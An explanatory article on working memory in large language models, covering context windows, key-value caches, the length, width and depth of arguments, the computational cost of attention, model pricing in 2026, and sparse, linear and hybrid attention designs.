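# Working memory in large language models and the complexity of the arguments they can follow, produce and have checked

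## What working memory means for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. While writing, it can take into account only a limited length of text, including the question and what it has written so far. The people who build these systems often call this text the model's working memory. The term comes from psychology, where it means the small store in which a person holds and reworks information during a task. A model's store is far larger than a person's, but it fails in different ways, and those failures affect how complicated an argument the model can follow, write down, or give someone else to check.

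### Tokens, layers and passes

Language models process text as tokens, which can be common words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, counts the instructions, every message, all documents and tool results, the answer, and any reasoning the model writes before the answer. Current Claude models take up to a million tokens, or about eight novels according to Google's *Long context*.

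The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each token's list draw on the lists of earlier tokens, weighted by their relevance, and then the layer reworks each list separately. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, whatever the network computes about the opening of a text has to be useful for every way the text might continue, as Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Transmission*. If the question comes at the end of a long document, the network can't use it while processing the document.

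In a single pass through its layers, a language model produces one token. It adds that token to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that information never moves back down the layers within a pass, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. Results from the top layers can reach the bottom layers only as a written token.

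An ordinary model carries nothing from one pass to the next except the text and some stored results computed from it. Those results are the key-value cache, which saves the network from reprocessing every earlier token each time it writes a new one. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention over this cache as a transient working memory. But the text fully determines what the cache holds, so a deleted cache could be rebuilt from the same text. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also contain a great deal of general knowledge, which Anthropic calls parametric memory in *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, but they ordinarily stay fixed while the model works. A result from step 12 of an argument is therefore available at step 200 only if it is still in the text or the model can derive it again.

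A language model hosting a game of hangman will say it has thought of a word, but no word exists unless it is written somewhere in the text. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. They played part of a game, then split the conversation into copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked, yes or no, whether it was some other word that fitted the board equally well. Standard chat models, whatever their size, failed to affirm one word and reject the rest.

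A short proof shows that they have to fail. Suppose CARE and CAGE both fit the board and the player guesses R. The right answer is yes for CARE and no for CAGE, but the model's input is the same either way, so its chance of answering yes is the same too. Giving the model a private notepad restored consistency. The chat products that Baldelli and colleagues tried, running on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, discarded the model's hidden reasoning, including the secret word, between turns. Anthropic says its developer interface now keeps that reasoning by default on newer models, so a word chosen in it would survive to the next guess, but only as text.

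Some designs loosen these rules. Meta's COCONUT feeds the network's internal numbers back in as input without turning them into a token first, and a looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes anything. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest chain of computation that never passes through readable text. Each round of feeding internal numbers back lengthens that chain, but written notes and summaries do not. The text below describes the ordinary design unless otherwise noted.

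### Three limits that come apart

The comparison with psychology is imperfect because a person's working memory is under active control, whereas the context window is mainly a passive buffer that the model reads from (*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, 2025). A model's ability to hold information can therefore be quite different from its ability to manipulate it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave standard psychological memory tests to six open models from 2024. All six repeated fifty digits with at least 99% accuracy. When they had to repeat fifteen digits in reverse, accuracy ranged from 83% for the best model to zero for the worst, even though fifteen digits come nowhere near filling any model's context window.

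A language model's working memory therefore has no single size, because it has three limits. The first is what fits in the context window. The second is what the model can combine in one step, and the part of the text that it can use correctly in its next step is its effective working memory. The third is what remains once the window is full and something must be removed.

A warehouse ledger of 2,000 lines, each marked "in" or "out", fits in a large context window many times over. A model can look up the entry on line 1,312, but it struggles if it must immediately say whether the ledger has more ins than outs, because the answer depends on every line. Schnabel and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of attention, that any fixed limit on the information carried forward from earlier text becomes too small for this majority question as the list grows. In their experiments, GPT-4o, Claude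 and Gemini failed on fairly small versions of such problems.

When the window fills up with other work, many systems use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier text. If the model has already counted the lines in writing and the summary records 1,040 ins and 960 outs, the hard question becomes trivial, but the entry on line 1,312 is no longer in the window.

A model can reach the second limit with very little text. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave small open models (up to 12 billion parameters) a list of names, each with an assigned task, and then asked for the task that went with one name. They recorded how long the list had to be before accuracy fell halfway from its single-item level to chance. The median was 3 pairs for models built with pre-2023 training recipes and 16 pairs, or a few lines of text,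 for newer ones. The results show that a model can fail to use text that fits easily in its context window, though the numbers themselves don't carry over to frontier models, which are much larger.

The third limit seems to take effect abruptly. In *Memory in the Loop* (2026), agents (models that work through a task over many steps) failed suddenly, and in three families of tasks they failed exactly where the span of facts they needed became larger than the window.

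### The length, width and depth of an argument

We need a way to measure arguments before we can say how these limits affect them. An argument can be treated as a network of statements, in which some are premises and each of the others follows from earlier ones. Proof complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much time and memory proofs require, treats proofs this way. *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (Nordström, 2013) describes a person at a blackboard who may write a premise, write a consequence of what is on the board, or erase something.

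The length of the argument is its number of statements, premises included. Its depth is the number of statements in the longest chain where each depends on the one before. Its width is the largest number of statements that must be on the board at once, for somebody who works as economically as possible. (Nordström's word for this is space. In his field "width" means the size of the largest clause, a different thing.)

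Width can be defined exactly using a game in which a player places pebbles on the statements of an argument. *The blue pebbling cost and the space in tree-like and negative Resolution* (Jaser and Torán, 2026) gives the rules. The player may put a pebble on a statement only if every statement it directly follows from already has one, and may remove a pebble at any time and reuse it. Premises follow from nothing, so the player can put a pebble on them at any time. Width is the smallest number of pebbles the player needs to reach the conclusion.

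Here is a proof in ten statements that if *p* is a prime number greater than 3, then *p*² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

| No. | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* is a prime greater than 3 | premise |
| 2 | *p* is odd | 1 |
| 3 | *p* is not a multiple of 3 | 1 |
| 4 | *p*² − 1 = (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1) | premise (algebra) |
| 5 | *p* − 1 and *p* + 1 are consecutive even numbers | 2 |
| 6 | Of two consecutive even numbers, one is a multiple of 4 | premise |
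| 7 | (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1) is a multiple of 8 | 5, 6 |
| 8 | *p* − 1 or *p* + 1 is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 9 | (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1) is a multiple of 24 | 7, 8 |
| 10 | *p*² − 1 is a multiple of 24 | 4, 9 |

The length is 10. The longest chain runs 1, 2, 5, 7, 9, 10, so the depth is 6.

To find the width, we write 1 on the board, derive 2 and erase 1. We derive 5 from 2, erase 2, add 6 and derive 7. The board now holds 5, 6 and 7, but we need to keep only 7. We write 1 again and derive 3 and then 8, erasing 1 and 3 once we have used them. We derive 9 from 7 and 8, erase those two, add 4 and derive 10. The width is 3 because the board never holds more than three statements, and two would not be enough, since 5 and 6 must both be there when we write 7.

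Keeping the board that small required writing premise 1 twice. Someone who writes each statement only once needs room for four, because they have to keep a statement from the other branch on the board while they write 7. Someone who also follows the order of the table needs room for five. Much of Nordström's survey is about this tradeoff between rewriting statements and using a larger board.

An argument can also require many statements to be held in memory at once even when every step is simple. In resolution, a simple proof system whose one rule combines two statements into a third, a proof of *L* steps never requires holding more than *L*/log *L* statements at once, up to a constant factor. Nordström reports that some formulas with proofs of that length do require that many, which examining the steps one at a time would not reveal.

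### Two arguments of 300 steps

Two invented arguments, both 300 statements long, show how far the measures can diverge.

The first is the narrow argument. Every step after the first follows from the step just before it and at most the two before that, as in a long calculation where each line rewrites the last few. The depth is 300, and the width is at most 4 because the board never has to hold more than three old statements and one new one.

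In the wide argument, the first 299 statements form forty short runs of seven or eight. Each run starts from a premise, proceeds one easy step at a time, and establishes one constraint on a timetable. Step 300 concludes that no timetable can meet all forty constraints, although for any thirty-nine of them there is a timetable that works. The argument's depth is only 9, but its width is 41 because the last step needs all forty constraints, which are scattered through the text, plus room for the conclusion. A running summary would help only if it could state what the constraints jointly imply in less text than the constraints themselves. Joining them into one long sentence would reduce the number of statements but not the amount of text the model has to take in.

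At thirty tokens a statement, either argument comes to about 9,000 tokens, under one percent of a million-token window, so the two are equally easy by the first limit. A model could follow the narrow argument with access to little more than the last three lines, as long as it used them correctly at every step. But if 300 dependent steps are more than it can compute in one pass, it has to write them out. The wide argument has hardly any depth, and a model could work through its forty runs in any order or all at once. Almost all of the difficulty is in step 300, where the second limit applies. If the window has filled up by then and the summary has lost even one constraint, the conclusion no longer follows.

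Much the same is true for a human checker. The narrow argument is tedious, but a patient reader can check it line by line and be sure of it at the end. To check the last step of the wide argument, the reader has to keep forty things in mind at once or keep looking them up.

That leaves two questions. How long, wide and deep are the arguments that models can follow and produce with the help of written reasoning, notes and other models? And do the limits that remain keep those arguments simple enough for people to check? A model that has to write everything down in small steps leaves a record that people can follow, but nothing guarantees that the record will stay narrow, or short enough for anyone to read.

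## What full attention costs as the text grows

Each statement in the narrow argument above depends on at most the three before it, or about ninety tokens. A network with full attention still compares every token with every earlier one, because the tokens that will matter cannot be identified in advance. For the argument's 9,000 tokens, it makes about 40 million comparisons in each layer, some forty times as many as the argument needs. The extra comparisons add almost nothing to the total computation at this length, but they can make up nine tenths of it at a million tokens.

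### Queries, keys and values

Each token enters a layer as a list of *d* numbers. (Engineers call *d* the model's width, which is unrelated to the width of an argument.) The layer multiplies this list by each of three tables of learned numbers to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token has, and the value contains the information itself.

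To update a token, the layer compares the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. For each comparison, it multiplies the query and key number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by a constant to get a score. It then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

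Suppose three tokens get scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output is 14.2.

In practice a layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. With *d* = 8,192, for example, it might have 64 heads that each use queries and keys of 128 numbers. The split lets different heads detect different kinds of relevance without changing the amount of arithmetic.

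### Counting the operations

We count each multiplication and each addition as one operation, so multiplying a list of *d* numbers by a table with *d* rows and *d* columns takes about 2*d*² operations. For a text of *n* tokens, a standard layer does the following work.

| Part of the layer | Operations |
|---|---|
| Making the queries, keys and values (three tables) | 6*nd*² |
| Scores: 2*d* operations for each of *n*² pairs | 2*n*²*d* |
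| Weighted sums: 2*d* operations for each of *n*² pairs | 2*n*²*d* |
| Combining the outputs of the heads (one table) | 2*nd*² |
| Reworking each token's list separately (two tables, each four times as large) | 16*nd*² |

Comparing tokens with each other takes 4*n*²*d* operations, and everything else takes 24*nd*². Language models compare each token only with earlier ones, so a program that skips the unused half of the pairs uses about 2*n*²*d* operations for attention.

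The two amounts of computation are equal when 4*n*²*d* = 24*nd*², which simplifies to *n* = 6*d*. With half the pairs, they are equal when *n* = 12*d*. For *d* = 8,192, these lengths are 49,152 and 98,304 tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, has this value of *d* and 80 layers. Its layers differ from the textbook version in several details, but their computation per token is within about 10% of 24*d*². The next table gives the computation for one such layer, with half the pairs.

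| Tokens | Everything else | Attention | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 91% |

The total computation grows 18-fold from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and 55-fold from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best. At that rate, a single chip would process all 80 layers in about 1.4 seconds for 10,000 tokens, 26 seconds for 100,000 and 24 minutes for 1,000,000.

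Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of the tables in the last row of the first list. This reduces the computation for "everything else" but not for attention, so attention becomes the larger part of the total at a shorter length than 12*d*.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A network can process all the tokens of a prompt at once because they are already there, but it has to write an answer one token at a time. Even with the key-value cache, each new token's query has to be compared with every earlier key. In each layer, attention takes 4*nd* operations for a new token with *n* tokens before it, on top of 24*d*² for the rest of the layer.

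These two are equal at *n* = 6*d*, or 49,152 tokens in the example. This is half the figure for a whole prompt, because the average token in a prompt has only half the text before it. For a token written after a million others, attention takes twenty times as much computation as everything else in the layer.

The attention computation for each new token therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text so far, and the total for a chain of written reasoning grows with the square of its length. Adding up 4*nd* over an answer of *m* tokens gives about 2*m*²*d*, exactly what reading the same text as a prompt would take. A chain of 128,000 tokens needs a hundred times as much attention computation as one of 12,800, but only about twenty times as much computation overall, because the rest of the layer's computation grows tenfold. If the chain follows a prompt of *p* tokens, attention takes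 another 4*pmd*, because the model also compares each token of the chain with the whole prompt.

### How much memory the cache takes

The cache holds one key and one value for every token in every layer. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for the key and the value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, and 2 bytes per number. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes per token. (A token is only a few letters long, so the cache takes up tens of thousands of times as much space as the text.) A million tokens need 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the network's own weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

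Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight query heads shares one set of keys and values. If each of its 64 query heads had its own set, storing the keys and values for a million tokens would take 2.6 terabytes. Sharing reduces that memory by a factor of eight but doesn't reduce the number of attention scores.

The size of the cache also limits how fast the network writes, because the chips have to read the whole cache from memory for every new token. A typical server with eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes a second, so it needs about 5 milliseconds to read the weights and 12 to read a cache of a million tokens. The provider can use one reading of the weights to write the next token in many conversations at once, but each conversation has its own cache, which has to be read separately. The cache of a 10,000-token conversation takes an eighth of a millisecond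 to read, so one customer with a full million-token window uses as much cache memory and reading time as about a hundred customers with conversations of that length.

### What FlashAttention and prompt caching save

The simplest way to program attention is to write the full table of scores to memory and read it back to compute the weights. For 100,000 tokens the table has ten billion entries, which at 2 bytes each is 20 gigabytes for a single head. Chips can calculate much faster than they can move data in and out of main memory, so they spend most of their time waiting for data.

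*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that never stores the table. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into the small, fast memory next to the chip's arithmetic units, computes the scores for that block, adds the results to a running sum, and discards the scores. The weights have to add up to 1, but the total to divide by is only available after the last block, so the method keeps a running total and rescales the earlier results whenever it changes. The answer is the same as with the full table, apart from rounding.

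FlashAttention saves memory and memory traffic. Its extra storage grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the full table of attention scores grew with the square of the length. Dao and colleagues used it to train GPT-2, a small early model, up to three times as fast. The number of operations is unchanged, at about 2*n*²*d* per layer, so the tables above still apply. FlashAttention also helps less with writing, because the model compares only a single query with the whole cache at each step and so never needs a large table.

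Prompt caching saves the operations that would be spent on reading the same text again. After answering, the provider keeps the prompt's key-value cache and reuses it if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so changing the first line of a document makes the cache unusable for the whole document, while adding a question at the end leaves it usable. Caching doesn't reduce the work of comparing each new token with everything in the cache.

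Long conversations depend on caching. If an agent takes 200 turns and each adds 5,000 tokens, the conversation reaches a million tokens. Every turn sends the entire conversation again, so the model receives about 100 million tokens of input. At the $8 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, that input would cost about $800. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million for cached text, which reduces the total to about $28, before any charge for writing to the cache. The total still grows with the square of the number of turns.

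The discount for cached input has grown much larger within a few months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers the model released in June 2026, lists $1 per million tokens for reading from the cache and between $12.50 and $20 for writing to it, depending on how long the cache lasts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the September model, lists $0.25 for reading. From June to November, the price of ordinary input fell by a fifth, from $10 to $8, while the price of cached input fell by four fifths.

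### Is there a faster way to compute the same thing?

FlashAttention reorders the operations in attention without reducing their number. Two theoretical results suggest that, in general, no algorithm can produce the same output with far fewer.

Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the time needed to compute self-attention, even approximately, must grow essentially with the square of the text's length. The hypothesis is about taking a logical formula made up of clauses of limited length and finding out whether some assignment of true and false to its *N* variables satisfies every clause. There are 2^*N* assignments to try. Roughly, the hypothesis is that as the length limit rises, no method does substantially better than trying them all.

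A matching problem links the hypothesis to attention. Given two collections of *n* lists of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some list in the first and some list in the second have no 1 in the same place. Computer scientists already knew that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm is much faster than checking all *n*² pairs. Attention can solve this problem if the first collection serves as queries and the second as keys, arranged so that pairs without any overlap get the highest score. If the scores are far enough apart, the exponential gives such a pair nearly all the weight, and the output of attention shows whether one exists. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore also solve the matching problem quickly, which the hypothesis rules out.

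This construction needs large scores, and Alman and Song (2023) worked out how large in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*. When queries, keys and values each contain about log *n* numbers, an algorithm can approximate attention very closely in almost linear time if the largest of these numbers grows more slowly than the square root of log *n*. Once the numbers reach that size, no algorithm is substantially faster than quadratic, again assuming the hypothesis. At that threshold a score can be about log *n*, and *e* raised to the natural log of *n* is *n*, so a single token can outweigh all the others combined. With a million tokens, its score must be about 14 higher than the others. Fast approximations seem unable to reproduce much of what people want a long window for, which is picking one relevant line out of a million.

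If the hypothesis is false, neither proof establishes anything. Both also concern the worst possible inputs, which may rarely occur in a trained network. They don't rule out making each operation more efficient, as chip designers do every year. They also apply only to computing this function, and sparse and linear attention, the subject of the next section, avoid these limits by computing a different one.

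### Windows and prices in December 2026

The leading models now have windows of almost the same size, though they differ in how much they can write at once.

| Model | Context window | Largest output | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 1,048,576 | about 1,000,000 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |

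The figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The prompt can take up at most 922,000 tokens of the context window. If the prompt is longer than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the price of input and cached input and raises the price of output by half. The higher prices apply to the whole request, so a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. A request that uses the entire window costs about $28.

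GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it at the top of OpenAI's range on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists lower prices: $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives those as the standard rates for prompts below 272,000 tokens, so longer prompts presumably carry a surcharge here too.

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one input rate and one output rate for Claude Fable 5.2, with no surcharge for long prompts. At those rates, a full context window costs about $12.

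The Gemini 4 prices took effect on December 1, when a 50% introductory discount ended. A third model, Gemini 4 Neon, costs $3 for input and $15 for output. It is less clear whether Google charges extra for long prompts. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists one rate for each Gemini 4 model, but a general footnote says that prompts above 200,000 tokens are charged at long-context rates. The footnote probably refers to older models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the page lists long-context rates of $4 instead of $2 for input and $18 instead of $12 for output.

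Gemini 4's output limit, the most it can write in a single answer, is by far the highest of the three. Google Cloud puts it at up to a million tokens, and AI Toolbox (2026), a software company that tracks these limits, reports a default of 65,536. The output limit rose from 64,000 tokens, while the context window was already about a million, although the headline of Eastern Eye's news report, *Google is giving its newest AI model a million-token memory*, describes the change as one of memory. The window has to hold both the prompt and the answer, so a million-token answer leaves room for a prompt of fewer than 50,000 tokens.

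### Why windows stop at about a million tokens

Context windows grew quickly at first. According to Google, models went from accepting 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000, before Gemini became the first to accept a million in February 2024. Nearly three years later, the best models of the three leading companies still have million-token windows. Larger windows are clearly possible, since Google offered 2 million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro later in 2024 and Meta advertised 10 million for Llama 4 Scout in 2025.

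Cost explains part of this. In the example with 80 layers, going from one million tokens to ten million would multiply the computation by 92, to about 37 hours on an H100, and the cache would take up 3.3 terabytes. Providers also seem to offer smaller windows where they can't charge by the token. Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens for developers, who pay for what they use, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 500,000 for the same model in the chat app, where customers pay a flat fee. According to AI Toolbox, the window in the Gemini app is 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and a million on the others.

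But prices rise much less steeply with length than the formulas suggest. For a prompt of 922,000 tokens, the example network does about ten times as much computation per token as for a short one. OpenAI charges double, and Anthropic lists no extra charge. None of the three companies has published the design of its current models. They may well use kinds of attention that need less computation in some layers, or they may spread the cost of a few long prompts over many short ones.

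Models also fail to make full use of a long window partly because their training uses texts of limited length. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, along with the way networks encode a token's position and the amount of computation required. Positions far into the text come up rarely in training, so the network learns little about handling them. Few documents are a million tokens long, and even fewer have endings that depend on details from the beginning. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on texts of at most 256,000 tokens and relied on the network to generalise to the rest of its 10-million-token window. Companies can still advertise large windows despite the shortage of long texts, but the shortage makes the far end of the window less useful. Mohsin and colleagues wrote about windows of 128,000 tokens, and it is hard to tell from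 outside how much the shortage still limits models that companies have trained for a million.

There is least evidence about demand, because companies don't publish how long their customers' prompts are. With Gemini 4, Google kept the window the same size and raised the output limit about sixteenfold, which suggests that customers needed longer outputs more than longer inputs. People whose material doesn't fit can still use methods from when windows were small, such as summarising earlier text or looking up only the relevant passages. These methods lose some information, but they cost far less than a window ten times as large.

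## Cheaper forms of attention and what they give up

Full attention takes a lot of computation because it lets each token draw on all the earlier text, any part of which might matter. Other designs let each token draw on only part of that text, or on a compressed record of it, so they can miss a token that matters. At a million tokens, they reduce the computation for attention by a factor of four to several thousand. What a design loses depends on how many premises the next step of an argument needs and how far back they are.

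### Sliding windows

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the most recent *w* tokens, including itself. This window is the reach of one layer, not the context window of the model. A layer does about 4*nwd* operations for a text of *n* tokens, so computation grows in proportion to length, and its cache never holds more than *w* tokens. With *w* = 128 and a million tokens, sliding-window attention takes about 3,900 times less computation than full attention.

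Information can still travel further than *w* tokens, because each layer reads lists that already contain something from earlier tokens. A network with *L* layers therefore reaches back about *L* × *w* tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this to rebuild a discarded sliding-window cache by reprocessing only the last *L* × *w* tokens. For the smaller model, V4-Flash, that is 43 × 128, or 5,504 tokens. But information from that far back has passed through dozens of intermediate tokens, which the network processed before the later token existed, so an exact figure is unlikely to be preserved unless training happened to favour keeping it.

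A window of 128 tokens is just enough for the narrow argument of 300 steps. To finish a statement, a model needs the 90 tokens of its premises and the 29 tokens of the statement it has already written. The same window would be enough for each of the forty short runs in the wide argument, but not for step 300. The window holds about four statements, and that step needs forty constraints scattered over 9,000 tokens.

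### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, each token attends to a limited number of tokens from anywhere earlier in the text. Some designs fix the positions of those tokens in advance, but recent commercial models mostly learn which tokens to select. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced the best documented method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

Each layer has a small extra component, the lightning indexer, with its own short queries and keys. For a new token *t* and each earlier token *s*, it computes

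score(*t*, *s*) = Σ weight(*t*, *j*) × max(0, query(*t*, *j*) · key(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the indexer's heads *j*. With two heads, products of 4 and −3, and weights of 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention to those alone.

DeepSeek started from a finished full-attention model, froze everything except the indexer, and trained the indexer's scores for 1,000 steps to match the weights that full attention gave each token. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole network for another 15,000 steps, on 944 billion tokens.

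The computation needed for attention itself now grows in proportion to 2,048*n* instead of *n*². But the indexer still scores every earlier token, so the computation needed for selection still grows with the square of the length. The method saves computation only because each score takes so little.

V4-Flash merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry before selecting, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. Its indexer has 64 heads with 128 numbers each and does about 16,000 operations per entry. The main attention has 64 heads with 512 numbers each and uses each entry twice, once for the score and once for the weighted sum, so it does about 131,000 operations per entry. Because the indexer has to score every entry, selecting can't reduce the number of operations by more than a factor of eight, however long the text is.

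For one token written after a million others, the indexer takes 4.1 × 10⁹ operations per layer. Attention to the 512 selected entries and the last 128 tokens takes 8.4 × 10⁷, about a fiftieth as much. The indexer uses lower-precision numbers, so the difference in time is smaller, but *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) confirms that in long texts the indexer takes more of the writing time than attention to the entries it selects.

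Neighbouring layers tend to select mostly the same tokens, so *Multi-layer Indexer* lets a layer use the previous layer's selection instead of waiting for its own. *IndexCache* (2026) also reuses selections across layers. *AttentionIndex* (2026) speeds up the search by approximating it, and measures the loss by recall, the share of the tokens selected by an exhaustive search that the faster search also finds.

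That layer cannot use a token that the indexer ranks too low, even if the token would have changed the answer. In the wide argument, the forty constraints come to 1,200 tokens, so they fit into a selection of 2,048 if the indexer ranks all of them highly. A hundred such constraints would not fit. The model might still be able to use them all, since every layer and every new token gets a fresh selection, but it would have to collect them in stages.

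So far the losses look small. DeepSeek compared an experimental version of V3.2 with its full-attention predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, and found similar results on short and long texts. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents by the firm Artificial Analysis, the sparse model scored four points higher. Sparse attention was the only change to the architecture, which makes this a much better comparison than most. But the sparse model had also trained on some 946 billion more tokens, which could hide a modest loss. Both models were also built for 128,000 tokens, where selecting 2,048 keeps one token in 62, while at a million tokens the same selection would keep only one in 488.

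### Linear attention and state-space models

Linear attention keeps a single table of fixed size instead of the earlier tokens. It drops the exponential from the attention formula and uses each product of query and key directly as a weight, so the output is the sum of (query · key) × value over all earlier tokens. Because the query is a common factor in every term, the layer can add up the products of keys and values in the table in advance and multiply the query into it when it arrives. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer works this out for a model whose keys and values each have 128 numbers. The table, or state, has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

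Writing a token into the state and reading from it takes about as many operations as attending to 128 tokens. Linear attention therefore takes about as much computation as the sliding window above, but its state contains some information from the entire text.

Getting one value back out is difficult. Suppose each key is two numbers and each value is one. Token A has the key (1, 0) and the value 5, and token B has the key (0, 1) and the value 7. Multiplying each key by its value and adding the results gives the state (5, 7). The query (1, 0) returns 5 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 5, which is A's value. Adding token C, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10, changes the state to (11, 15), and the query for A now returns 11 instead of 5.

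A and B didn't interfere with each other because their keys were at right angles. Each key is a list of 128 numbers, and at most 128 such lists can all be at right angles to each other, so in a text with more than 128 keys, some must overlap.

Newer versions limit the damage by correcting the state instead of just adding to it. In the example, before C is written, its key (0.6, 0.8) returns 8.6 from the state (5, 7). C's value is 10, so the layer adds only the missing 1.4, multiplied by C's key, and the state becomes (5.84, 8.12). C's key now returns exactly 10, and A's returns 5.84 instead of 11. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which combines this correction with gradual forgetting, at a separate rate for each row of the table.

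State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state from token to token, fading its old contents and adding new ones. Mamba2, a later version, has no correction step. According to codepointer, Zhang and colleagues compared such designs on three artificial tasks: repeating a sequence backwards, recalling the value paired with one of many keys, and tracking a stack of items. By 1,024 tokens, Mamba2 scored zero on all three. Kimi Delta Attention reached full accuracy on the first two, so the rule for updating a state matters as well as its size.

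### Counting what a state can hold

Whatever the update rule, the size of the state limits how much text the network can reliably reproduce. A state of *B* bits can take 2^*B* different values, and a vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*^*n* texts of length *n*. Once *V*^*n* is larger than 2^*B*, at least two texts must leave the network in the same state. It then continues the same way after both, so it can't reliably reproduce both. Reproduction can therefore be guaranteed only for texts of at most *B* / log₂*V* tokens. A key-value cache has no such limit because it grows with the text.

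This limit is surprisingly high for real models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, or about 17.3 bits per token. Its 69 linear layers have 96 heads each, and at 16 bits per number their states add up to 1.7 billion bits. That is enough to encode about 100 million arbitrary tokens, a hundred times its context window. Overlapping keys cause errors long before that point, and the network can use only the capacity that training has taught it to use.

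*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) turned the counting argument into a proof about copying, and showed that a network with just two layers of full attention can copy far longer texts. In its experiments, full-attention models learned to copy from fewer examples than fixed-state models and generalised better to longer texts. Pretrained state-space models were also much worse at copying passages and looking up entries. These were pure fixed-state models from around the time of Mamba's release, and few developers would now build a leading model that way.

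If a question comes after the document, a linear layer has to fill its state before processing the question, and it can't recover a detail that has faded by then. The forty constraints of the wide argument contain only about 21,000 bits, so they fit easily in the state. Whether they last until step 300 depends on whether the network treated each one as important when processing it. The narrow argument is much easier because its premises are always among the latest things written to the state.

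### Hybrids in the open-weight models of 2026

Most of the leading open-weight models combine layers that need less computation with layers that can attend to tokens further back. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, and 24 of full attention. They alternate in a ratio of three to one, so information that a linear layer has blurred is available again, token by token, a few layers later.

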